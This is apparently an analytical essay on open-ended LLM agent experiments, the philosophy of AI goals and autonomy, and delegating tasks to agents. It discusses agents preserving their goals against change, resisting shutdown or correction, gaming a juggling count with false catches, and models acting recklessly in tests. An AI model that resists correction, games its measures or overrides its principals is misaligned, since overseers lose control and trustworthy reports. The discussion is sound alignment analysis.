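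The clearest foresight was within single projects. Before agent 12 laid out a Christmas tree on the ground, it wrote a program that placed the blocks from south to north so that the finished trunk would not be in its way later, with a detour for the branches on the far side. Agent 9's program for a twelve-block sundial worked less well. Each block it placed got in the way when it fetched the next, so the agent had to finish some of the work itself. Agent 1's falling throw also showed foresight, because the agent predicted the result of something it had not yet tried and used that prediction to choose its next experiment. All of these plans were written down, and the recordings cannot show any planning that happened only inside the model.

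Early discoveries often helped with later goals that the agent had not yet chosen. In hour 3, Agent 9 learned that it could make blocks with the rock. In hour 4, it decided to spell its name and used 31 blocks to do so. Similarly, the agents took their notes into tests they did not know were coming. This is good evidence that what they learned was useful, but not that they were preparing for anything. They had also been told, in the template for their notes, that the file's purpose was to guide future behaviour.

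### How much the prompt matters

The island agents had no task, but their instructions encouraged activity. Eko's personality file described it as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever the agent stopped, the software sent a message asking it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

The researchers therefore ran five more agents without the personality file and with a much shorter prompt. They found no clear difference in the range of activities, which suggests that the agents did not need to be told to be curious. But those five agents still received the messages asking them to continue, and they had the same template for their notes, which suggested marking uncertain beliefs as hypotheses and recording what would confirm or refute them. Some of the agents' scientific manner may have come from this template. Szeider's agents also had more direction than "no external task" implies,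 because their prompt described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore.

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, compared prompts directly. It placed 20 agents in a grid world with scarce food. Each agent could live for at most 100 steps, died sooner if it ran out of energy, and could reproduce. Agents could also leave written texts, such as maps or rules, for others to find. The researchers used three endings for the prompt and ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps:

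| End of the prompt | Average survival of the population | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the rules of the world | 1,590 steps | 2.3 |
| "No set goal", with suggestions such as exploring, cooperating or fighting | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| A "desire to create and innovate" | 108 steps | 9.6 |

The agents that were told to create wrote the most, but they seldom looked for food or reproduced, and their populations hardly outlived the first generation. A few words about motivation in the prompt had changed their priorities enough to cause these deaths. The prompt had also asked them to balance creativity with survival, so they failed to foresee the consequences of their behavior, or at least to act on that foresight.

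The difference in survival between the other two prompts is too small to mean much with five runs each, but the agents wrote more than twice as much when the prompt invited them to choose their own goals. The agents had some motivation even when the prompt gave only the rules, because it explained how agents die and each agent had personality traits, including one for how strongly it was inclined to reproduce.

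In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) tested a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in a folder of files. Their software told the agent to propose a task before solving it. The agent explored the folder only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. If it failed to record that it had finished a task, it proposed the same one again in the next run. It proposed the most varied tasks when asked to save each task with its actions and the outcome. When a user suggested more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice but did not save the advice, so the effect soon disappeared.

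The setting can affect what agents do as much as the wording of the prompt. *Read and Ignore* (2026) examined 93,594 turns by agents, most of them without a specific task, in public-service scenarios with records to read. In 27% of all turns, the agent reread a file. Only 18.7% of the open-ended runs produced a document or a task of the agent's own choosing. The agent stated that it needed an instruction in 32.4% of the open-ended scenario runs, compared with 1.2% in an empty test environment. A likely reason is that models have learned to expect instructions in a workplace. When the researchers assigned a task, the agent produced a document in 86% of the runs, but read the records it was supposed to summarise in only half.

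Given these results, we can't safely predict an idle agent's behavior at work from its behavior on an island. An agent that invents games in a world full of blocks might spend its time in an office rereading files.

### Replies from the operator

Szeider's agents could write to a human operator, who replied briefly and only when asked. Some replies still affected the run. For example, the Gemini agent that tried to predict its own actions had first asked about its purpose. The operator told it that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate, and that the agent had to find its own goals. The agent then chose emergence as its topic, and the operator approved its definition and supplied examples.

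In one Opus run, the agent linked its own nature to a theorem in logic. When the operator questioned the link, the agent turned to scientific theories instead. Later, it asked what would count as winning if their conversation were a game. The operator answered that the game could not be infinite, "since I'm mortal", and the agent spent the rest of the run on how limits create meaning.

Sonnet and Opus sent about eight messages per run, compared with 2.3 for GPT-5 and 0.7 for o3, so the operator had more chances to influence Sonnet and Opus, the models that mostly studied themselves. The operator's influence cannot easily explain why they started studying themselves, because the Opus agent was already writing about the paradox of being both experimenter and experiment in its first cycle. It could explain some of the topics they moved on to. The island study avoids this problem because no human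 intervened during a run.

### Habits from training

Szeider gave every model the same prompt, so the differences between models are the best evidence that training affects what an idle agent does. He thinks GPT-5 and o3 took on projects because their training had rewarded completing tasks. Nachkov and colleagues saw a similar influence in the tasks their agent chose, which included a calculator, a password generator and several programs for checking prime or square numbers, all common exercises in the text that models learn from.

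The island results also depended on the model. Five agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five that used Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did a much narrower range of things than the Claude agents. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents laid out a pattern on the ground. But the GPT, Kimi and Claude agents each ran in a different company's coding software, which may account for part of the difference. Comparisons between Claude models avoid this problem because they used the same software. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each measure of play.

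MIT Technology Review reported on the island study in October 2026. According to RFID世界网's *AI独处30小时会自创游戏* (2026), a Chinese reprint of the article, the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu said the agents might only be following their prompt and imitating people. Cloos conceded that it could all be role play, but replied that the agents had also learned from it.

Both could be right. Hearts, constellations and basketball are familiar from human writing, so imitation explains well why the agents chose them, but not how they knew that a rock on this island produces blocks. The throwing technique falls in between. A model could know from physics texts that a thrown object keeps some of the thrower's speed, but it had to experiment to learn that the simulator worked this way and when to release the block.

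According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the same article, Norelli described the missing piece in AI as a machine that can learn by itself, without anyone providing demonstrations or rewards. That fairly describes the 30 hours on the island, but it leaves out the training that had already taught Claude to write programs, test ideas and keep notes.

### Language models as judges

The island runs produced far more text than people could easily read, so the researchers used Claude models to classify the agents' activities and score their play. Claude models also analysed the agents' behaviour in *TerraLingua*. A judge from the same model family as the agent might accept the agent's description of what it did too readily, and Eko's descriptions were sometimes wrong. Agent 10, for example, recorded a ten-round juggling success in its log and built a monument to it before it found that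 most of the catches were false.

Szeider found that models can disagree widely as judges. He had all six models rate each of the 18 runs on a ten-point scale, from no inner experience to experience as rich as a human's. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.23. GPT-5 gave its own runs an average of 1.0, while Sonnet gave the same runs 7.3. These ratings suggest that a different judge could give a very different score for something as open to interpretation as make-believe. They do not show that the island classifications are equally unreliable, because whether a model built a tower is much easier to judge than whether it has experiences.

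The island researchers reduced the risk by telling the judge that talk alone did not count as play and that finding no play was acceptable. They also checked some of the agents' claims against recordings of the island, which confirmed that all eight agents that reported reaching the Spire had done so. The one-hour tests measured physical results, such as the number of objects on the Spire, so the evidence that the agents learned something useful is stronger than the evidence that they were playing.

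## Are an AI system's self-chosen goals its own?

Without being asked, one of the agents on the simulated island set itself the challenge of juggling blocks and kept trying until it succeeded. Whether juggling was the agent's own goal depends on what it takes to own a goal. Philosophers usually discuss this as a question about autonomy, a word that engineers use in a different sense.

### Working alone, choosing means and choosing ends

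A self-driving car with nobody at the wheel works without supervision. It chooses means, such as a detour round a traffic jam, and sets subgoals, such as reaching the next junction, but it does not choose its final end, which is to reach the address the passenger typed in. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, points out that engineers call such a car autonomous because it acts without human guidance. Philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, generally reserve the word for an agent that decides for itself what to pursue, such as one that chooses to devote itself to knowledge or justice. Totschnig calls this full autonomy. According to Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, it is what worries people most about autonomous AI, because they imagine a superintelligence whose self-generated goals conflict with ours.

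The General Problem Solver chose means and subgoals, but only for a goal that a person had entered. The juggling agent is harder to classify because its prompt invited it to do what it wanted. One could say that its final end was to follow the prompt and juggling was only a means, but by that reasoning an employee whose boss says "enjoy your day off" doesn't choose an end either, however they spend the day.

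### Would a rational agent ever change its final goal?

Several writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro, have argued that a rational agent would not choose a new final goal. Totschnig, who disagrees, calls this the finality argument. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent has a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, and it takes whichever action it expects to serve that goal best.
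2. It judges every action by the final goal it has now, including the action of changing that goal.
3. If it changed its final goal, it would stop working towards the old one and so achieve less of it.
4. By its present goal, the change is therefore a loss.
5. So a rational agent will never change its final goal.

Bostrom's best-known example is an AI system that makes paper clips. Suppose such a system runs a factory, makes ten boxes of clips a day and has two days left. After the first day, it could replace its goal with one based only on the number of bricks in the factory walls, which is 5,000. It would then end with ten boxes of clips instead of 20. That is a worse result by its present goal, so it keeps that goal.

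The second premise does most of the work. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares three kinds of agent that differ in how they judge the future. If each box or brick counts as one point, they would score the factory's options like this:

| Agent | How it judges tomorrow | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By today's goal, knowing that a new goal would change what it does | 20 | 10 |
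| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have tomorrow | 20 | 5,010 |
| Ignorant | By today's goal, assuming that it will go on making clips regardless | 20 | 20 |

The realistic agent resists the change, the hedonistic agent makes it, and the ignorant agent is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. The finality argument therefore holds for agents that judge the future by their present goal and foresee how a new goal would change their behaviour. Whether an AI system does both depends on how people built or trained it.

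Even a realistic agent will change its goal if doing so serves its current goal. Suppose the factory's owner plans to switch the system off tonight unless it also cares about keeping the floor clean. If it adopts the second goal, it might make six more boxes tomorrow, for a total of 16 instead of ten. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which proves a version of the finality argument, cites an earlier result by Jürgen Schmidhuber that allows for such cases. Under that result, a self-improving program can rewrite its goal only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its current goal.

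*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent can give up its goal without being irrational. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day and does not press the button. On the second day she no longer has the goal, so she is not failing at anything she is trying to do. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and is giving up something she needs to get it.

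The critic seems right. If Marian gave away her only ladder on the first day, most people would call that irrational, and losing the goal has the same effect on the wall. Southan and colleagues think a goal is different from a ladder, because an agent that has lost a goal can no longer fail at it. But they agree that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and deny only that rationality requires keeping it. Their argument therefore gives little reason to expect a realistic agent to change its goal. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would have some bias towards preserving them.

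In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis objects that the argument assumes a perfect reasoner. No agent can have a perfect model of the world, so an agent might change its goal by accident. An agent with little time might also settle for an action that is good enough, as Simon's satisficers do. And many AI programs have goals they can finish. If the factory's goal were ten boxes rather than as many as possible, the system would reach it on the first day and lose nothing by changing the goal that night.

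### Does the goal stay the same while the agent learns?

Totschnig himself replies that the finality argument wrongly treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world. He gives two reasons why they are connected.

The first is that an agent has to interpret its goal. The factory system might eventually use up all the paper in the world and all the people who could use a paper clip. It would then have to decide whether a bent piece of wire that can never hold paper is still a paper clip. If it decides that the wire isn't one, it has a reason to stop well before the paper and people run out, although its goal is still worded "make as many paper clips as possible". A technical definition of the wire's alloy and shape would help, but Totschnig argues that technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. An instruction to collect phlogiston, which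 chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would be meaningless today. *Fully Autonomous AI* notes in a footnote that Bostrom also thinks an AI system might suffer "ontological crises", in which its earlier ideas about values turn out to be confused.

This undermines the hope, which some people draw from the finality argument, that a well-chosen goal would keep a system's behaviour predictable. It does not refute the argument itself, because the system never decides to replace its goal. How far it undermines that hope depends on the system's design. If a fixed program counts clips by their shape, the system can learn what clips are for without changing the count. A language model told to "help the customer" has no such program and relies on what it has learned about helping people.

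Totschnig's second reason is that a system with a general understanding of the world would know that goals need justification. It would see that people want clips to hold papers together, and that clips nobody can use have no value. He concludes that it would adopt only goals it considered valid. He therefore thinks that both the fear of a paper-clip AI and the hope of keeping a human-level AI under control are unfounded.

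The second reason is less convincing. The factory system could learn everything people believe about value, correctly predict that they would call its clips pointless, and still rank futures by the number of clips. Totschnig must also assume that an agent will stop pursuing a goal once it understands why the goal is pointless. Even people don't always do this; a collector can agree that another teapot serves no purpose and still buy it.

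Dennis also doubts that a system must be able to change its final goal to be fully autonomous. A system whose fixed goal was to serve humanity could make paper clips while people needed them, then switch to something more useful. Many people would call that system autonomous. Dennis adds that designers might be able to give a system its values, whereas Totschnig describes only values that the system finds for itself.

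### Popa's case that the goals belong to people

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa (2021) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that an AI system's behaviour makes no sense without its higher-level goals, which come from the people who design, train and approve it. Popa accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and set subgoals, and would call this a minimal kind of agency.

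Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. When the information is ambiguous, the software overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the user to get help. It may do so in a situation no programmer anticipated, but the decision makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help.

Popa uses this account to argue that people remain responsible when a machine learns behaviour that its makers could neither predict nor control. Andreas Matthias had raised the problem in 2004 that nobody may seem responsible in such cases. Popa calls this conclusion a conceptual mistake, caused by looking only at the machine's operations and ignoring what people built it to do. Suppose a toy robot meant to entertain a child learns to race around the flat and injures the child. Even if nobody can trace the calculation that led to the collision, anyone can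 see that entertainment should not endanger children and that the design should have prevented this. People may share the responsibility. For the mental-health software, those responsible could include the designers, the clinicians who judged it suitable for the patient and the institutions that approved it.

The account fits the mental-health software better than the juggling agent. The researchers wanted to see what the agents would do. Juggling served that purpose, but no step in the agent's plans aimed to satisfy the researchers' curiosity. Someone's reason for creating an agent can differ from the goals the agent then pursues. A couple might have a child so that somebody will inherit the farm, but the child's interest in astronomy is not therefore a subgoal of running the farm.

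Popa's conclusion about responsibility does not need such a strong claim about goals. A dog's owner may be responsible when the dog bites someone, even though the owner did not give the dog its urge to bite, because the owner is responsible for keeping a dangerous animal under control. Developers can be responsible for an AI system in the same way, even if the system chose its own goal.

### Evolution and upbringing

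People did not choose the sources of their goals either. Evolution gave them hunger and fear, and parents, teachers and friends supplied much of the rest. If a goal that comes from outside cannot be one's own, people have no goals of their own.

Popa contrasts the goals of living things, which come from nature and nurture, with those of AI systems, which come from designers with a purpose. Evolution has no purposes but parents can, so the contrast is much weaker for nurture than for nature. Parents may start a daughter on the violin at four because they want a musician in the family. If she still loves playing at 40, few people would say that her goal of playing belongs to her parents.

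Designers also do not choose everything that a system pursues. For example, nobody wanted the language model in the grid experiments to collect useless keys. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet many people do not want children.

Three other differences seem more important than where the goals came from:

- **Control.** A developer can retrain a system, run many copies of it or erase its memory every hour, as the island researchers did. Parents have nothing like this power over a grown child.
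- **Needs.** An animal that finds no food dies, so eating matters to it whatever anyone else wants. Popa separates this kind of self-maintenance from the ability to pursue goals. Current AI agents mostly lack it, and in the simulations of agents that had to eat, programmers decided what counted as death.
- **Revision.** The violinist can ask whether music is worth the practice it demands, and stop if she decides that it is not.

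Developers' control over a system gives them responsibilities for it that parents do not have for an adult child. The ability to revise a goal is the most plausible test of whether it is someone's own, because this test doesn't depend on where the goal began. Defenders of the finality argument say people change their deepest goals only because evolution left them with muddled motives. Totschnig thinks people sometimes do so because their view of what is valuable has changed.

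A machine could in principle revise its goals in this way, though the island agents provide little evidence that current machines do. The agents dropped some goals, but the clearest cases followed an obstacle or an accident, such as losing the ring in the sea, rather than a judgement that the goal was not worth pursuing.

### Should a machine respond to reasons?

If revising goals for good reasons is part of intelligence, designers might want machines to do it. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, defend this view against the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell thinks it is a mistake to give machines fixed objectives, because people cannot specify what they want precisely enough. He proposes that machines try to satisfy people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are.

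A calculation shows why uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let its user switch it off. Suppose the machine assigns a plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the machine first lets the user decide whether to switch it off, and the user knows which case is true, the user will stop the bad plan, making its value 0 instead of −10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. If the machine assigned a 100% chance to the plan being worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting.

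Wright and Sparks agree that uncertainty is essential, but they find its role in Russell's theory ad hoc. They also object that people sometimes want things that are pointless or wrong. Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to write fake customer reviews. Russell's machine might ask whether the owner really wants this, but a "yes" would remove that uncertainty. Wright and Sparks want a machine that also considers whether the goal is good, and so would count deceiving customers as a reason against it. Such a machine would still have reason to be uncertain, because it could be wrong about what is good. They do not claim that machines can have the freedom that Kant thought autonomy requires.

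Their proposal handles the fake reviews better, but it weakens the machine's reason to let people switch it off. A machine that judges goals for itself might decide that the person trying to switch it off has a bad goal. People also disagree about which reasons are good, and a machine could learn to recite reasons without acting on them. Dennis describes more limited working methods, such as an "ethical governor" that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target if attacking it would break the laws of war. Such rules restrict how a system pursues its goal without determining what the goal is.

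### Testing for a stored goal

Asking whether a goal is a system's own first requires evidence that the system has a goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on a system to test whether it stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to have one.

A marble in a bowl and a heating system with a thermostat show why intervention is useful. The marble rolls back to the bottom after a push, and the heating brings the room back to 20 degrees after somebody opens a window. Both seem to seek a particular state, but only the thermostat has a stored target. Turning the dial to 22 changes the temperature the heating maintains, without requiring any other change to the system. The marble has no such setting, so somebody can move its resting place only by tilting or reshaping the bowl.

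An experimenter could do something similar with the juggling agent by editing its notes to say that the unsolved challenge was three blocks instead of two. If the agent then practised with three, the notes would have been storing its goal. If it noticed the edit and went back to two, something else would be stabilising the original goal. The island researchers deleted beliefs from agents' notes but then gave the agents set tasks, so they were testing skills rather than goals. Even if the notes did store the goal, that wouldn't show whose goal it was, since a thermostat stores a temperature that somebody else chose.

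Other 2026 proposals test behaviour under pressure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes FIT-Eval, a scoring system by Chiappetta and Mahari that measures, among other things, whether a system keeps a stable goal when instructions are ambiguous or somebody tries to redirect it. The lowest score for purpose means the system only reacts to its immediate situation. The scores are meant to help people manage risk, and a high score is not necessarily good, since a system that holds on to its goal may also resist correction. A stable goal also doesn't show where the goal is stored, because a model might stay on task only because the instruction is still in its input.

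*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a test that looks inside the agent, as part of research on compulsive behaviour. In the standard psychological experiment, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the researcher then makes the food worthless to it. An animal that is pursuing the food should stop pressing, while one that is acting from habit will continue. An artificial agent might also continue for either of two reasons, which predict different results:

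| Why the agent continues | When the problem appears | Knowledge of what its actions lead to | After researchers silence the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | After brief or long training | Impaired | It still continues |
| Excessive habit | Only after long training | Intact | It responds to the change in value |

Silencing the link is especially useful with language models, because their training text includes descriptions of habits and they might reproduce the expected behaviour for that reason alone. But this method works only if researchers can separate the parts of the agent that handle goals from those that handle habits.

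That separation is difficult in practice. In the grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves only by altering every layer at once. They inserted activity from versions of the grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing everything the model has computed about a map is much like showing it a different map. The experiment therefore did not find a single place, like the thermostat's dial, where changing the goal would redirect the agent and leave the rest of its computation about the map unchanged.

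*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether any such test can be objective. On this view, calling a system goal-directed means only that a particular formal model fits it well, and another model might fit equally well. This is a fair criticism of tests based only on observing behaviour, since an observer can always find some goal that the behaviour serves. Interventions can do better when the competing descriptions predict different results. Describing the thermostat as having a stored target lets us predict where the room's temperature will settle when the dial moves to 25. Saying that the marble "wants" to be at the bottom of the bowl adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity and the shape of the bowl.

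## How much of the goal should be fixed before a decision is delegated?

A thermostat's goal is a single temperature, but most decisions that people delegate involve more complicated goals. Someone who asks an AI agent to arrange a business trip may not have decided how much to pay for an extra hour of sleep, or what to do if the airline cancels the flight. They could settle these questions now, settle them as they arise, or leave them to the agent. Herbert Simon analysed a similar choice in 1951, in the relationship between an employer and a worker.

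### Settling the task now or later

In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) distinguished two ways of paying somebody to work. In a sales contract, both sides agree on a specific action and its price. In an employment contract, they agree on a wage and a range of actions, and the employer later chooses an action from that range. Simon called the range the worker's area of acceptance. A typist might agree to type or file whatever the employer asks, but not to clean the windows.

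*雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか* (鵜野, 2020), a Japanese review of the model, describes when each side would want an employment contract. Workers will accept one if they do not much mind which action the employer chooses, or if the wage makes up for an unpleasant action. Employers will pay extra for such a contract if they cannot yet tell which action will be best.

In the model, each action has a value V to the employer and a cost C to the worker, such as effort or boredom. If both are measured in money, the joint gain is V − C, because the wage only moves money from one side to the other. If both sides knew every value and cost in advance, they would agree on the action with the largest joint gain and then bargain over the wage, which would make their agreement a sales contract.

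Uncertainty gives them a reason to wait. Suppose a sales contract would specify action a, while an employment contract would let the employer switch to action b. The wage is the same either way, so the employer will switch whenever b has the higher value, whatever it costs the worker. The employment contract produces the larger joint gain if

E[ (V_b − V_a) − (C_b − C_a) | V_b > V_a ] > 0.

In words, on the occasions when the employer switches, the employer's average gain must exceed the worker's average extra cost.

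Suppose a shopkeeper needs help on Saturday. Serving customers is worth 100 to the shopkeeper and costs the worker 20. Working in the store room costs the worker 30, and is worth 140 if a delivery arrives and 40 if it doesn't, which are equally likely. A sales contract would specify serving customers, because the joint gain is 80 and the store room averages only 60. Under an employment contract, the shopkeeper sends the worker to the store room only when a delivery arrives, and the joint gain averages 95.

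If store-room work cost the worker 70, the shopkeeper would still order the move, but the joint gain would average only 75, so the two should leave the store room out of the contract. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for including it. If store-room work were worth 180 with a delivery and nothing without one, its average value would still be 90, but at the original cost of 30 the employment contract would produce a joint gain of 115.

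Most real jobs mix the two kinds of contract. As 鵜野 explains, Simon extended the model to jobs with many separate terms, some of which the worker decides:

| Who settles the term | When this works best |
|---|---|
| Both sides, in the contract | Their interests conflict sharply, or they already know what is best |
| The employer, later | The best choice is uncertain, the conflict is mild, and the employer has more at stake |
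| The worker, later | The best choice is uncertain, the conflict is mild, and the worker has more at stake |

In Simon's model, employers ignore the worker's costs after agreeing on a wage. He noted that an employer who considered those costs might be able to hire people for less, but only if workers trusted the employer to keep considering them.

Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt (2012), in *Use and Abuse of Authority*, tested how much this trust matters. In their experiment, one task produced the largest joint gain in half the rounds and another did in the other half, with a gain of 160 each time. A third task always brought the employer the most revenue, but it cost the worker so much that the joint gain averaged only 80. The best sales contract produced an average joint gain of 100. An employment contract was therefore much better than a sales contract if the employer was fair, but worse if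 the employer was selfish.

The employers said in 98% of their job offers that they would not demand the third task. When players could not recognise one another from round to round, employers demanded it about half the time anyway. Workers became reluctant to accept, and the share of employment contracts settled at about 40%. The share was above 80% when players could recognise one another and so avoid an employer who had exploited them. The prospect of losing a good working relationship protected workers better than employers' promises, which did little.

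### When the agent does the choosing

An autonomous system reverses the roles in Simon's model. The principal, the person or organisation that wants the task done, gives an instruction first, and the agent makes the later choices. Any limits on those choices therefore have to protect the principal rather than the worker.

Some human jobs already work this way. In *Complexity and Contract*, the economist Bentley MacLeod (2000) gives the examples of firefighters and emergency-room doctors. Their employers expect them to understand the aims of the job and decide accordingly, because they often have to act before anyone can instruct them. In Simon's model, by contrast, workers were left a choice if they cared about it more than the employer did.

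Suppose a traveller needs a hotel for a conference that will take place at one of two venues, with equal chances. The organisers will announce the venue on Thursday. A room near the right venue is worth 10 to the traveller, and a room near the wrong one is worth 4. The traveller can choose among three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Average worth |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent now which hotel to book | ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 |
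| Wait until Thursday, then instruct the agent | 10 − c |
| Let the agent choose on Thursday | 10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q |

In the table, c is the burden on the traveller of dealing with the matter on Thursday, and q is the probability that the agent chooses correctly. q can be less than 1 because the agent might misread the announcement or pick a hotel on the wrong side of a river.

If c is 1, waiting is worth 9. Letting the agent choose is better only if 4 + 6q is more than 9, so q must exceed 5/6, or about 83%. An agent that is right 70% of the time produces 8.2 on average, which is better than choosing a hotel now but worse than waiting.

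In general, discretion beats waiting if

q > 1 − c/d,

where d is the difference in worth between the right action and the wrong one. Suppose the wrong hotel would make the traveller miss a job interview, so that it was worth −40 instead of 4. Then d would be 50, and the agent would have to be right more than 98% of the time to justify saving the traveller a cost of 1. If the traveller were in surgery on Thursday and c were 4, waiting would be worth only 6 in the original example. The agent would then only have to do better than a coin toss, because the next best arrangement would be to choose a hotel now.

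The traveller can also combine these arrangements. Suppose the announcement is clear four times out of five, and the agent is then right 95% of the time. When the announcement is confusing, the agent can only guess. Letting it choose every time is worth about 9.2. If it asks the traveller only when the announcement is confusing, the average rises to 0.8 × 9.7 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.56, but this requires the agent to be able to tell when it is confused.

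An overly specific instruction also does less harm when the agent can ask about it. MacLeod showed that if the two sides in Simon's model can renegotiate before the work begins, a sales contract leads to the best result. When a delivery arrived, the shopkeeper could offer the worker extra money to move to the store room, and would do so only if the move was worth more to the shopkeeper than the smallest payment the worker would accept. An agent that has been booking the wrong kind of hotel can check with the traveller before it pays. A firefighter has no time to renegotiate, and neither does a system that has to react within a second.

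A fourth arrangement is to write a rule now: book the north hotel if the organisers choose the north venue, and otherwise book the south one. This would make the booking what Simon later called a programmed decision, and the arrangement would be worth almost 10. But the traveller would also need rules for other possibilities, such as the north hotel being full or the organisers moving the conference online.

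### Why a stated goal leaves gaps

MacLeod calculated how quickly such rules multiply. Suppose a job has several tasks, and on any given day each task can be more or less valuable and more or less difficult. Each task then has four possible conditions, so there are 4ᵏ combinations for k tasks. If it cost one cent to decide what the worker should do in each combination, a complete contract would cost:

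| Number of tasks | Cost of a complete contract |
|---|---|
| 2 | 16 cents |
| 5 | About $10 |
| 10 | About $10,000 |
| 15 | About $10 million |

With three levels of value and difficulty instead of two, the cost for ten tasks would be about $35 million. A computer would also run out of time if the job had enough tasks, so the limits of the human mind are only part of the problem.

A general goal such as "make as many bottles as possible" needs no list because it applies to every situation, including those that nobody has considered. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used a bottle factory to show why such a goal is dangerous. A factory programmed for maximum productivity might fill its warehouse with bottles that nobody would buy, and its owner could go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months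 earlier.

Wiener's most serious example was a machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might "win a nominal victory on points" and leave the country in ruins. Wiener compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

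A badly chosen goal does less damage if people can correct it in time. Wiener argued that they might be too late, because a machine can act faster than people can react and because people may not understand what it is doing until it has finished. His evidence that machines could surpass their makers was a draughts program that beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. The bottle factory is a less convincing example of the danger, because an owner who looked in the warehouse once a week would notice the problem long before going bankrupt.

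Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare AI reward functions with contracts between people. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) explains that a complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, aligning the agent's incentives exactly with the principal's aims. Real contracts leave things out, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are unavoidably wrong in some respects for similar reasons, and that research on incomplete contracts can help AI researchers deal with this.

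The comparison is useful, but gaps in a contract and gaps in a reward function have different effects. If a contract does not cover a situation, the parties know to consult other sources, such as the law, custom or each other. A reward function still produces a number in a situation its designers did not foresee. Suppose the three-room robot earns 1 for delivering the cup, and nobody thought about the cat asleep in the doorway. Running over the cat then scores the same as waiting for it to move, or higher if speed counts.

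A human assistant would step over the cat without being told. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that fill gaps in an incomplete agreement as people do, by drawing on the norms and institutions around it. Language models come closer to this than a robot with a simple reward function, because their training text contains much about what people expect. But the principal still has to decide how much to leave to the model's understanding.

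### Precise goals and vague goals

A principal can cause trouble by specifying a goal too precisely. MacLeod describes how the manufacturer Lincoln Electric began paying its secretaries by the keystroke. One of them earned more than average by hitting the same key repeatedly during her lunch break. This met the stated goal but didn't produce the useful documents the company wanted.

In a similar case from 2026, the juggling program on the simulated island reached a high count through false catches. The agent cancelled that record, which suggests that it cared about more than the count. Other systems have been less careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reported that the company's models had pursued their tasks recklessly during some tests.

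Stating only the part of a goal that is easy to measure can be worse than stating none of it. MacLeod gives the example of a homeowner who can measure how fast a builder works but not how well. Paying for speed makes the builder put less effort into quality. If this effect is strong enough, the homeowner should offer no reward for speed and rely on the builder's ordinary standards.

That advice assumes the builder already has some standards. An agent that only maximised a score would put no effort into anything the score left out, so removing the reward for speed would leave it with nothing to do. The advice suits a language model better, because the model has learned habits of good work from training. Telling such a model to finish a report as fast as possible could make the report worse than asking for a good one.

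Vague goals fail in a different way, because the agent has to fill in the details and may do it badly. The prompt for the *TerraLingua* agents, for example, left them to decide how to balance creativity with survival, and some wrote texts and neglected food. A rule such as "find food whenever your energy is below half" might have saved them, although the researchers did not test one.

A principal can sometimes judge work afterwards instead of describing good work in advance. A restaurant owner, for example, tastes the food instead of defining a good sauce for the chef. MacLeod argues that this suits complex jobs and works best if both sides tend to make the same judgements, even if they are sometimes wrong. If the owner and chef disagree about sauces, the chef cannot tell which ones will earn a bonus.

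Judging the result afterwards works well for a draft report, which the principal can reject. It works much less well when an agent sends emails or makes payments, because the damage may already be done. The principal could set limits in advance on the few actions that would be hard to undo, for example by capping what the agent may spend, and leave the wording of the report open.

### Dice, taxes and dishonest instructions

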